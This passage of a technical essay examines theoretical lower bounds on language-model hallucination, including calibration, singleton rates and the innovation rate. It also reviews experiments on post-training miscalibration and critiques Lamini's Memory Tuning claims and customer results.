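The bound is only useful if *δ* is small. The previous section described in words why minimising the training loss should make it small, and the calculation is short. Multiply the probabilities of all likely responses by a factor *s*, then rescale everything so that the probabilities add up to one again. If likely responses make up a share *m* of what the model generates and a share *t* of the source, the loss changes by

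−*t* ln *s* + ln(*sm* + 1 − *m*)

At *s* = 1, the slope of this expression is *m* − *t*, which has absolute value *δ*. If *δ* isn't zero, moving *s* slightly in one direction will reduce the loss. So a model at a minimum of the loss has a *δ* of zero, provided that training could have made this simple adjustment.

For example, if *m* is 60% and *t* is 50%, the best factor is 2/3, and it lowers the loss by about 0.02 per response. For a gap of one percentage point instead of ten, the gain would be only about 0.0002, because the gain shrinks with the square of the gap. Pretraining therefore penalises large gaps strongly but tiny ones barely at all. A model that always abstains gives every real answer a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if the source answers even one question, and pretraining would never produce such a model.

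A *δ* of zero is easy to achieve, since a model that gives every possible response the same probability has it without having learned anything. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities and samples of its training text could estimate *δ* by comparing how often responses exceed the threshold in the training text and in the model's own output.

Kalai and colleagues write that earlier work has formally shown that minimising the loss leads to calibration. The paper they cite, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), proves only that a predictor is close to calibrated if adjusting its outputs with simple functions can't reduce the loss much. Whether a trained network meets this condition is an empirical question, and Błasiok and colleagues call it plausible that well-trained ones do.

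Language models face an extra difficulty because they produce an answer one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is fixed as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that a base model can do this if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed.

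They tested this in over 650 experiments, using models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, mathematics and facts chosen to be hard. For each question, the team drew 50 answers from a model, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They then checked how often that group's answer was right. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, nor were models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems.

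This supports the premise for base models, although Nakkiran and colleagues did not measure *δ*. They looked only at each model's most common answer, whereas *δ* counts all responses above the threshold. They also gave the base models five worked examples before each question.

### Facts that appear once, now as questions

The reduction yields a number only if someone knows the misclassification rate. For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate can stand in for it. In the version by Kalai and colleagues, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible answers and independently of all other questions. The source gives this answer with some probability that depends on the question, and otherwise abstains. A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, however often they also respond to it with "I don't know". The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number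 of singletons divided by the number *N* of training examples. Whatever the learning algorithm, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that the trained model can't depend on the answer to a question that the training data never answer. We can therefore treat that answer as if it were drawn after training. Suppose the answer is a date, and the classifier labels 10% of the possible dates valid. It then mislabels a random false date 10% of the time and the true date 90% of the time, which averages to 50%. If it labels 40% of the dates valid, the two error rates are 40% and 60%, and the average is still 50%. The classifier is no better than chance on unanswered questions, and twice its misclassification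 rate is about equal to the missing mass. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, as in the 2024 theorem.

The illustration with 20% of birthday facts leaves out the other terms, which can be large. With a million training examples and perfect calibration, the floor is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 8%. With 100 million examples it is about 18%, and with fewer than roughly 300,000 there is no floor. Even with unlimited data, the floor would stay slightly below 20% because of the 2/364 term.

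The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people, so Einstein's birthday counts every time it appears. The floor likewise weights each question by how often the source produces it, so a 20% floor doesn't mean that the model is wrong about 20% of all people.

As in 2024, a simple memorising algorithm shows that the floor can't be much higher. When the answer to a question never appears in the training data, the version by Kalai and colleagues abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the case with 100 million examples, it errs at most about 20.1% of the time, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is between 18% and about 20.1%. The theorem gives no floor for capitals of countries, because they all appear many times and their singleton rate is therefore zero. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

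### Errors that come from a poor model

The reduction covers all errors, not just wrong birthdays. Language models seldom write "Greatings. How kan eye help?", because misspellings follow patterns and are easy to tell from correct text. The misclassification rate for spelling is therefore low, so the bound on spelling errors is low too. But a classifier can also fail on text that follows a pattern if its model fits that pattern poorly.

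The trigram models mentioned earlier, which predict each word from only the previous two, are the simplest example. Kalai and colleagues take two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", with "her mind" and "his mind" as the only possible endings. A trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability after each sentence. If that probability is 80%, the model is wrong 20% of the time in the first sentence and 80% of the time in the second. The average error rate is 50% whatever the probability, and more training data can't reduce it.

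For questions with exactly one valid response, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the bound without *δ*:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × (lowest misclassification rate that this type of model can achieve)

*C* is the number of possible answers. In the example, *C* is 2 and the lowest misclassification rate is 1/2, which gives an error rate of at least 1/2. This bound does not depend on calibration because the model has no valid way to abstain. A better type of model avoids the error entirely. Extending the example's model to look back eight words would let it see "She" or "He", but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10³² possible eight-word sequences, far too many to learn one by one. Modern networks can use distant words without storing every sequence.

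The cause of letter-counting errors is harder to identify. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to tokens, since a model receives DEEPSEEK as something like D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as eight letters. Larni (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks such as counting letters and spotting palindromes, and found that how the text was split strongly affected their accuracy.

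But tokens don't make counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could store the number of Ds in each token of its vocabulary and add them up. For DEEPSEEK that would be 1 + 0 + 0 + 0. Unlike the trigram model, a model that miscounts letters has the information it needs but doesn't use it properly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families counted letters barely better than chance, which was 33% in that test. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same count, usually one, for almost every word, which looks more like a fallback answer than a failed attempt to count.

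DeepSeek-R1's success at spelling out the word, described earlier, fits this diagnosis, since writing out the letters lets the model work with them individually.

Limited memory can also make a model a poor fit for facts that its training data contain. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a model that has to distinguish known facts from a vast number of other plausible claims. They prove that if memory is short, the most memory-efficient solution under the usual loss gives high confidence to all the facts and to some of the false claims. Their limit on what a given amount of memory can achieve applies to any classifier that thresholds a score, including the one in the reduction.

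### How much the simplifications matter

The classification test draws false answers with equal probability, but a real model doesn't give them equal probability. Suppose a model has learned that Kalai's birthday is in autumn, and spreads its probability evenly over the 91 autumn dates. It still errs 90 times out of 91, or 98.9% of the time. But the classifier labels all the autumn dates valid and the rest invalid, so it correctly labels the true date and about three quarters of the false ones, and the bound falls to 24%. If only autumn dates are counted as plausible, the bound rises to 98%. Both bounds are correct, but the bound can be far below the model's error rate when many of the false answers are easy to rule out.

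The floor based on the singleton rate relies on the stronger assumption that the *correct* answers are equally likely too. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of many other facts. If one answer to an unseen question has a 50% chance of being right and countless others share the rest, a calibrated model errs about 75% of the time instead of nearly always. Uzunoglu and colleagues raised this objection to the 2024 theorem.

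The singleton theorem also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect even more hallucinations without this assumption, but they don't prove it. The bound could become weaker, since every way of abstaining counts as a valid response. If dates had one format but there were 50 ways to write "I don't know", the correction for birthdays would grow from 2/364 to 51/364, or 14%. If every date also had 50 wordings, the correction would stay small. Different wordings seem to have little effect on calibration. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were about as well calibrated when they answered in full sentences as in a word or two.

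The argument is harder to apply to longer texts. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. A biography with 20 statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, would then count as an error 64% of the time, although on average only one of its 20 statements would be false. Error rates for whole responses therefore aren't comparable to error rates for single facts.

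The least realistic assumption is that users ask the same questions, in the same proportions, as the training text. Most of a base model's training text isn't dialogue. Kalai and colleagues concede this and write that one may expect even higher error rates when the assumption fails. That is plausible for trick questions such as "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", the preprint's example of a prompt unlike the training text. But the error rate could also be lower. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and users ask only about celebrities, a model may hardly ever be wrong. If they ask only about people whose birthdays the training text never mentions, a model that always names a date will almost always be wrong. One can't use the singleton rate to predict how often a chatbot's users will see errors without also knowing what they ask.

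## What happens when a model gives up calibration

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the hallucination rate is roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration, so a badly calibrated model can hallucinate less often than a well-calibrated one. Poor calibration doesn't guarantee a lower rate, because a model that keeps repeating the same falsehood is also miscalibrated. The effect depends on whether the model puts its probability on true statements or false ones.

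### Breaking calibration on purpose

Miao and Kearns (PNAS, February 2026) tested how the singleton rate, miscalibration and hallucination are related. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times, following a Pareto distribution, so that a few facts had very many copies and most had few. They then drew 10,000 records from these copies. They could set the singleton rate by changing the shape of the distribution.

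As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 100%, the theorem would put the minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model near 100%, so these bigram models must have been far from calibrated. Measured miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns don't treat "half the singleton rate" as a law, because the exact relationship varied with the data and with the type and size of the model.

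They could measure miscalibration exactly as the 2024 theorem defines it because they had built the source and knew how often each fact appeared in it.

Developers of real models don't know the source's true frequencies, so Miao and Kearns propose a substitute for the exact measure of miscalibration. It groups statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then compares each group's share of the training data with its share of the model's output. Miao and Kearns derive a new version of the floor from this measure, but that version can't hold for every model. If a model reproduces true training data with exactly the same frequencies, it never hallucinates. Yet the two shares agree in every group, so the new floor on its hallucination rate is close to the singleton rate. Using fresh text from the source instead of the training data would avoid this problem. The experimental results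 don't depend on the substitute, because Miao and Kearns report miscalibration by the exact definition.

They then kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made the bigram models less calibrated. They took a random subset of the training records and counted every pair of neighbouring items in them one extra time, as if those records had appeared again. Doing this for 312 of the 5,000 training records, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest when the singleton rate was high. Repeating every record once has no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves their proportions unchanged.

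Repeating a training record can reduce hallucination. Suppose the training data consist of two film records that share a director and nothing else. After the director's name, a bigram model is equally likely to pick either film's genre, so it mixes up the two films half the time. If the first record appears twice, the model starts with that film two thirds of the time and, independently, picks its genre two thirds of the time. The film and genre now match with probability 4/9 + 1/9, or 56%, so the hallucination rate falls from 50% to 44%. The model has no new information about either film, and the rate falls only because it writes about one of them more often than the source does.

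The results for transformers were less consistent. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned (further trained) four older models on invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. When they trained T5-Small on data with a singleton rate of about 28% and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training, the hallucination rate in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%. Repetition at the start of training made no difference to T5-Small's final rate. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, early repetition reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, but late repetition increased them. Repeating biographies at both stages didn't help any of the four models.

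Miao and Kearns also tested whether T5-Small could complete prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". After the late repetition, its error rate on these prompts stayed roughly the same, whereas under normal training the rate kept falling slowly. So the model hallucinated less mainly because it more often produced facts it had already learned. This works when a model chooses its own subject, but a chatbot's users may ask about a person whose biography wasn't repeated in training.

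All four transformers have fewer than a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and Miao and Kearns only fine-tuned them on short, artificial biographies. The experiments therefore don't show what repetition would do during the pretraining of a large model on ordinary text. Miao and Kearns expect better results from repeating singletons rather than random examples, but they haven't tested this. Copying every singleton would reduce the measured singleton rate to zero without changing the missing mass, because the training data would still lack the same facts. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might mention the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could make it worse at learning general rules.

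### Calibration before and after post-training

Real models lose some calibration without anyone intending it. OpenAI's 2023 calibration curves for GPT-4 show that the model became less calibrated after reinforcement learning. This fits the trade-off that Kalai and Vempala describe, but it doesn't show that worse calibration reduced hallucinations, since post-training changes many things at once.

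Developers rarely publish such curves any more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of tests but none on calibration.

For open models, outside researchers can make the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models and the assistants made from them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 disciplines. They sorted the models' probabilities into ten ranges and compared the average probability in each range with the share of options that were correct. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each range, so a perfectly calibrated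 model scores zero.

| Model (parameters) | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
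| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and more than tripled the calibration error. Post-training caused most of the increase in calibration error. The assistants were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the team asked for the confidence.

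The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from the same Mistral lineage. The base model and a version trained on example dialogues were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on people's preferences between answers, was much less well calibrated. This fits the theory, because training on examples uses the same loss as pretraining, and preference training doesn't.

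*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models can lose a different skill, matching a target distribution over many outputs, even without preference training. Assistants from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families were further from the targets than their base models, by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Mistral assistant had the second-largest gap, although its developer describes its post-training as training on examples only. The base models weren't reliable either. Of these measurements, this is the closest to the theorem's notion of calibration, because it concerns how often a model produces something and uses the same kind of distance. But it measures distance to a chosen target, not to the source of the training text.

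For the newest commercial models, researchers usually ask the model to state its confidence, and the results vary greatly by task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example:

- When it had to recognise AI-generated portraits, its average stated confidence was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).
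- In the question-answering test of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it was about 98% confident in most of its answers and got about 82% of them right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same test, and became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave the Ultra version 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average stated chance of resolving a conjecture was 62%, but it resolved only about 10%.

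Calling a model calibrated or miscalibrated therefore means little unless the task is named. Newer models are also not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but that one of Google's newest small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the worst calibrated in the study.

None of these figures can be used in Kalai and Vempala's formula, which requires how often a model writes each fact unprompted. The measurements still suggest that the calibration premise fits base models much better than assistants. But miscalibration in the form of overconfidence does not reduce hallucination. If an assistant puts all its probability on one guess about a stranger's birthday instead of spreading it over the year, it will be wrong just as often on average. To hallucinate less, it has to move probability to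 facts it has learned or to "I don't know".

### The innovation theorem

Das and Srivastava drop calibration from the argument and instead consider a model's innovation rate, the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that, given the training data, every unobserved statement is equally likely to be true.

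Under these assumptions, a model with an innovation rate above zero almost certainly has a hallucination rate above zero too. If the source contains at most *K* facts and there are |*U*| unobserved statements, any unobserved statement that the model can generate has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance of being true. With a million falsehoods for every fact, as in the diary example, that chance is less than one in a million. So the probability that the model can generate at least one falsehood is more than 99.9999%, whether or not it is calibrated.

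By itself this says little, since a model might generate that falsehood once in a trillion outputs. A second result therefore limits the rate. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(*δ*|*U*|))

The proof limits lucky guesses in the same way as the 2024 theorem. On average, at most *K*/|*U*| of the probability that the model gives to new statements falls on true ones. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds 1/*δ* times its average with probability at most *δ*. For the diary model at 99% confidence, the factor in brackets is 0.9999, so if 10% of what the model writes is new, at least 9.999% of what it writes is false.

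Das and Srivastava also prove a far weaker bound that holds with near certainty. With probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by *K* + 1. If no statement gets more than 1/(*K* + 1) of the model's probability for new statements, all *K* facts together get at most *K*/(*K* + 1) of it, and the rest falls on falsehoods. If one statement gets more than 1/(*K* + 1), that statement is almost certainly false. With a million facts and an innovation rate of 10%, the guaranteed hallucination rate is only about one in ten million.

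Neither bound depends on the amount of training data. More data can shrink the missing mass, so a calibrated model would produce fewer new statements. But if the model still produces new statements 10% of the time, they will be false about as often as before, because the extra data don't indicate which of the remaining unseen statements are true.

In the theorem, calibration and a large missing mass force a model to generate new statements, and the equal-likelihood assumption makes those statements false. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if it makes the model generate fewer new statements.

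Das and Srivastava also restate their bounds in terms of the missing mass, but the result is too weak to be of much practical use. It divides the missing mass by *K* + 1 and then subtracts miscalibration. With a million facts and a missing mass of one half, the first term is about 0.0000005, so even a tiny miscalibration leaves no positive lower bound. Kalai and Vempala's bound is much stronger if their second regularity condition also holds.

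### A model that only repeats its training data

Under these assumptions, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never innovating. A model that has stored the million diary entries and generates only lunches from them has an innovation rate of zero. Its hallucination rate is also zero, because the theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors. A model that did the same with real training text would repeat any false claims the text contained.

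This model is accurate but miscalibrated. In the diary example, a calibrated model had a hallucination rate of at least 49%, so a model that never hallucinates must have a miscalibration of at least 0.49. It also assigns zero probability to about half of the diarists' future entries, so training on next-token prediction would never favour it over a model that gives new lunches some probability.

The model could still put known facts into new words, because the theorem is about pieces of information. It could also say "I don't know" without this counting as new information, since Kalai and Vempala treat a text without any factoid as already observed. But it couldn't combine two facts to reach a conclusion that isn't in the training data, or make any claim, true or false, about a lunch that the data don't mention.

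Simple models can come close to only repeating their training data. Das and Srivastava trained models on invented biographical records to predict each item from the previous one to four items. The models that used at least three items rarely produced a new record. Every new record in this experiment was false, so the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were equal.

### Where new statements can be true

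Invented biographies satisfy the equal-likelihood assumption almost by construction, so Das and Srivastava ran another test with 2,350 short customer reviews. They generated new texts with models that predicted each word from the previous one to six words, then had a human judge and four language models decide whether each text could be a review. The share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But a text that couldn't be a review is usually garbled rather than plausible and false, so this test provides little evidence about hallucination in the sense used here.

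If we relax the assumption and let some new statements be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one, the term that Das and Srivastava subtract in the brackets is multiplied by *r*. In the diary example with 99% confidence, the floor is still 99% of the innovation rate when *r* is 100. It disappears when *r* is 10,000, even though the most likely new statements would then have only about a 1% chance of being true.

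Mathematics offers many statements that are both new and true. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 17 < 124,398, which perhaps nobody had written down before. A model that has learned to compare numbers can keep producing new inequalities like this one without hallucinating.

The same holds for much harder statements. Khaitan and colleagues used open conjectures, whose solutions can't have been in the training data, yet GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resolved about one in ten of them. Wrong proofs vastly outnumber right ones, so lucky guessing can't explain this. The model also tended to estimate higher chances of success for the conjectures it resolved, though its estimates were far too high overall. Its estimates therefore carried some information about which of its new statements would be right, which the equal-likelihood assumption rules out.

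Checking can help even when a model's first attempts are mostly wrong. If one proof in ten is correct and a reliable checker rejects the other nine, everything the combined system publishes is new and true, although the model's error rate is still 90%. Das and Srivastava similarly describe hallucination as a consequence of innovation without feedback about meaning. A proof contains everything a checker needs, but checking a sentence about a stranger's lunch requires a witness or a record.

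## The argument from memorisation

The theorems so far mainly concern facts missing from the training data. But models also get facts wrong that are in the data, and calibration explains little about those errors. *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Li, Consul and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to developers stopping training too early. On this account, a model has only a rough idea of most facts after a single pass over the text, so it confuses them with similar ones. If developers kept training on the facts that matter until the model predicted them perfectly, it would stop getting those facts wrong.

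All twelve authors worked at Lamini, a start-up that sold this kind of training under the name Memory Tuning, and much of the paper presents the company's own model. Their result concerns only "specific targeted hallucinations", so they call it more modest than the proof by Xu and colleagues that every model gets some question wrong, although the paper's title suggests a much broader result. They don't mention Kalai and Vempala's theorem.

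### From one pass over the text to a false answer

Developers usually train a base model for about one epoch, or one pass through the training text. Li and colleagues trace this habit to the Chinchilla recipe, a 2022 rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text. One epoch makes sense if the goal is to predict new text, since a model learns more about language from fresh text than from text it has already seen. But if a fact appears only once in the training text, the model's weights are then updated on it only once.

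Li and colleagues give the example of the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which had a training loss of about 1.75 after roughly a trillion tokens. A loss of 1.75 on a token means the model gave the right token a probability of *e*^−1.75, or about 17%. The other 83% goes to wrong tokens, and Li and colleagues argue that much of it goes to tokens similar to the right one, such as other dates when the right token is a date. A program that draws its answer from these probabilities will often name a wrong date, even though the right one was in the training text.

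Lamini used the same idea in its product announcement to explain why models can still be wrong when given the right document. The document makes both the right answer and nearly right answers more likely.

Li and colleagues propose looking at the loss on individual facts instead of the average. Their method, Memory Tuning, trains a model on chosen facts until the loss on them is close to zero, without changing the loss on everything else. They add that removing duplicate documents may increase hallucinations, because fewer facts are then repeated. Kalai and Vempala also gave deduplication as a reason to expect many facts to appear only once.

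### How low the loss has to be

The paper's abstract refers to a theoretical construction in which simple networks hallucinate when their training loss is above a threshold, but the paper contains only a drawing of three probability distributions: one nearly flat, one concentrated on a few similar tokens, and one entirely on the right token. It states no theorem and gives no value for the threshold.

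For an answer that consists of one token, it's easy to work out what such a threshold could be:

| Loss on the answer | Probability of the right answer | Errors if the program draws at random | Errors if it always picks the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 17% | 83% | possible |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% | none |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | none |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | none |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | none |

Once the loss falls below ln 2, or about 0.69, the right token has more than half of the probability, so a program that always picks the most likely token makes no errors on this fact. The losses add up over longer answers. If an answer has 20 tokens with a loss of 0.05 each, drawing tokens according to their probabilities produces the whole answer correctly only 37% of the time, but always picking the most likely token produces it every time.

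Requiring a loss of zero is therefore stricter than necessary. When the loss on every token of an answer is below 0.69, the mechanism Li and colleagues describe can produce an error only through randomness in choosing tokens. This is a problem for their claim that such randomness can't sufficiently explain hallucinations.

The average loss is also a poor measure of how accurately a model reproduces facts. Much of it comes from places where several continuations are fine, such as "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". A model with an average loss of 1.75 can still have almost no loss when predicting Einstein's birthday.

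A high loss also doesn't force a model to hallucinate. A model that always answers "I don't know" can have an infinite loss, as described earlier, but it never says anything false. A theorem that derives hallucinations from high loss would need a further premise, just as Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that the model is calibrated.

A low loss doesn't guarantee truth either, because it only measures how well the model fits its training text. If the text gives a wrong date, a model with zero loss has learned the wrong date. If half of the documents give one date and half give another, and nothing before the date distinguishes them, the loss on the date can't fall below ln 2, however long training continues.

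### The randomisation test

The main experiment tests whether a model can memorise arbitrary strings without losing what it already knows. Li and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a set of test questions that people often answer wrongly, such as whether reindeer can fly. They trained one model on these questions with random 32-character strings as the answers and, for comparison, another with the real answers.

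Li and colleagues froze the weights of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and trained only a LoRA adapter, a set of small added matrices that adjust the frozen ones. The adapter had rank 32 (the rank determines how many parameters it has), and they trained it for 100 epochs. The loss fell to nearly zero on both the real answers and the random ones, and the two curves looked much alike.

Because the strings are random, this tests only memorisation. General knowledge cannot help a model guess a string, and if the strings consist of capital letters and digits, like the product code used as an example elsewhere in the paper, there are 36³², or about 6 × 10⁴⁹, possibilities. A model that reproduces a string must therefore have stored it.

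Li and colleagues then gave both models questions that neither had trained on, and report that training on random strings left the answers mostly unchanged. They also ran the tests with a Mistral model and with MMLU, the multiple-choice test. They conclude that models have enough capacity to memorise large sets of facts, and that doing so takes about 100 times as many training steps as usual.

The design and half of the title come from a well-known image recognition experiment published in 2017 by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. They gave training images random labels and found that standard neural networks could still learn every label. The same networks, when trained on real labels, can recognise new images, so their capacity to memorise couldn't explain why they generalise.

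However, Zhang's team trained networks from scratch on random labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. Li and colleagues started from a pretrained model, left its weights unchanged, and tested it on other subjects, so it is less surprising that it kept most of its knowledge. Their result concerns adding facts to a pretrained model, and doesn't show what would happen if a developer ran all of pretraining for 100 epochs.

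### How much the test shows

The claim that models can memorise random strings is credible. In independent work, Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random tokens and found that, on a small model, the adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter.

The evidence that memorisation does no harm is much weaker. Li and colleagues write that a model with 0% accuracy on a recall task and one with 100% have approximately the same MMLU score, but they don't give either score. They print a table of answers to six questions, one of which was in the training set. If the training had spoiled a third of the model's answers to unrelated questions, the other five, chosen at random, would still all show no damage 13% of the time. The table also leaves out the original model's answers, so readers can only compare the two trained models with each other.

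Both models answer four of the five questions correctly. The fifth is how many ribs men have compared with women. Most men and women have the same number, but both models hallucinate a difference. The model trained on random strings gives men 2.3 to 3.4 more ribs, and cites a study in the Journal of Anatomy. The model trained on real answers gives men 14 ribs and women 12, and attributes this to the National Institute of Dental and Craniofacial Research. So the paper's own examples include a model that has memorised true answers to near-zero loss and still invents a fact about something else.

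Li and colleagues also don't say how many questions they trained the models on, only that they used a subset, so readers can't tell whether the models memorised a "large dataset". The main text describes strings of 32 characters, but the appendix describes strings of 32 bits, which would be far shorter.

A low training loss also shows only that a model can complete the exact wording it was trained on, and users may ask about the same fact in different words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a good test of recall should cover the trained facts without copying the training examples, but they report no results from such a test.

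No independent team appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment. In the closest test, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 real facts that it had previously got wrong. It learned 500 of them completely, but its TruthfulQA scores fell as the number of new facts grew. Pletenev's team used a smaller adapter, a higher learning rate and only 10 epochs, so their results don't refute Li and colleagues' findings, but they do show that memorising new facts can change a model's answers to unrelated questions.

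Li and colleagues also say that their result rules out missing, outdated, biased or conflicting data as sufficient explanations of hallucination. The experiment can't show this. Every training question came with an answer, so the experiment never tested what a model does when the answer is missing. It shows that extra training can fix some errors, but errors can have several causes, and fixing one doesn't rule out the others.

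They are also too optimistic about how many facts would fit. They write that 2 billion extra parameters would let a model recall at least a billion facts precisely. This estimate seems to rest on a theorem by Zhang's team that a simple network with slightly more than 2*n* weights can match any *n* inputs to any *n* outputs. Each output in that theorem is a single number, and the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A string of 32 letters and digits contains about 165 bits. At the rates Tan and colleagues measured, it would take up roughly 50 to 80 parameters, so 2 billion parameters would hold about 24 to 41 million such strings.

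### A million memory experts

Training a whole model for 100 epochs would be extremely expensive, so Li and colleagues designed Lamini-1, in which learning each fact changes only a small part of the model. Lamini-1 consists of a pretrained model with frozen weights, called the backbone, and about a million small adapters, called memory experts. An index assigns experts to questions.

To store a fact, the system takes three steps:

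1. It compares the question with the index and selects a few experts, for example 32 out of a million.
2. It freezes the backbone and the selection mechanism, so that only the selected experts can change.
3. It trains those experts until the loss on the answer is low enough.

When someone later asks the question, the system selects the same experts and adds their adjustments to the backbone. Ideally, the facts about one subject don't disturb the facts about another, because they are in different experts.

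The selection of experts has to stay the same for this to work, because if it changed during training, the system might store a fact in one set of experts and later search another. Li and colleagues therefore train the selection mechanism for about one epoch and then freeze it. Different facts can still share an expert. If a million facts each use 32 of a million experts, every expert serves 32 facts on average, and the paper doesn't measure how much those facts interfere with one another.

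Li and colleagues repeated the randomisation test with Lamini-1, and its loss also fell to nearly zero within 100 epochs. They say that the computation needed to store a fact no longer depends on the total number of parameters. Adding experts needn't add much computation to a training step, but every question still has to pass through the entire backbone. DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng invested in Lamini, pointed out in *Getting the Facts Right* that it's unclear how much computation the design saves, because the paper doesn't say how much is needed to fine-tune Llama 3 in the usual way. Li and colleagues also claim a new state of the art in factual recall after one hour of training on eight chips, but their paper doesn't compare Lamini-1 with other models.

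Customers also couldn't tune a model that they had already tuned, according to *Memory Tuning*, a page of Lamini's technical documentation. To add facts, they had to start again from the base model, which is a serious drawback for facts that change often, such as prices and job titles.

### Lamini's customer results

Lamini advertised that Memory Tuning had raised a large customer's accuracy from 50% to 95% and cut its hallucinations from 50% to 5%. Lamini's *How a Fortune 500 slashed hallucinations to create 94.7% accurate LLM agents* gives the details. The customer wanted a model that translates analysts' questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Earlier versions invented columns that the database didn't have, or wrote dates in the wrong format, so the queries returned nothing.

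The system answered five of the test's 19 questions correctly before tuning and, judging from the 94.7%, 18 afterwards. If the questions had been a random sample of what analysts ask, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after tuning would be about 74% to 99.9%.

The 19 test questions weren't a random sample, because the customer had picked the easiest ones that still caused trouble, all about a single table. The team then used examples from these questions to guide the production of about 1,000 training pairs, and checked the model against all 19 after each round of changes. A model can improve on such a test without improving equally on new questions.

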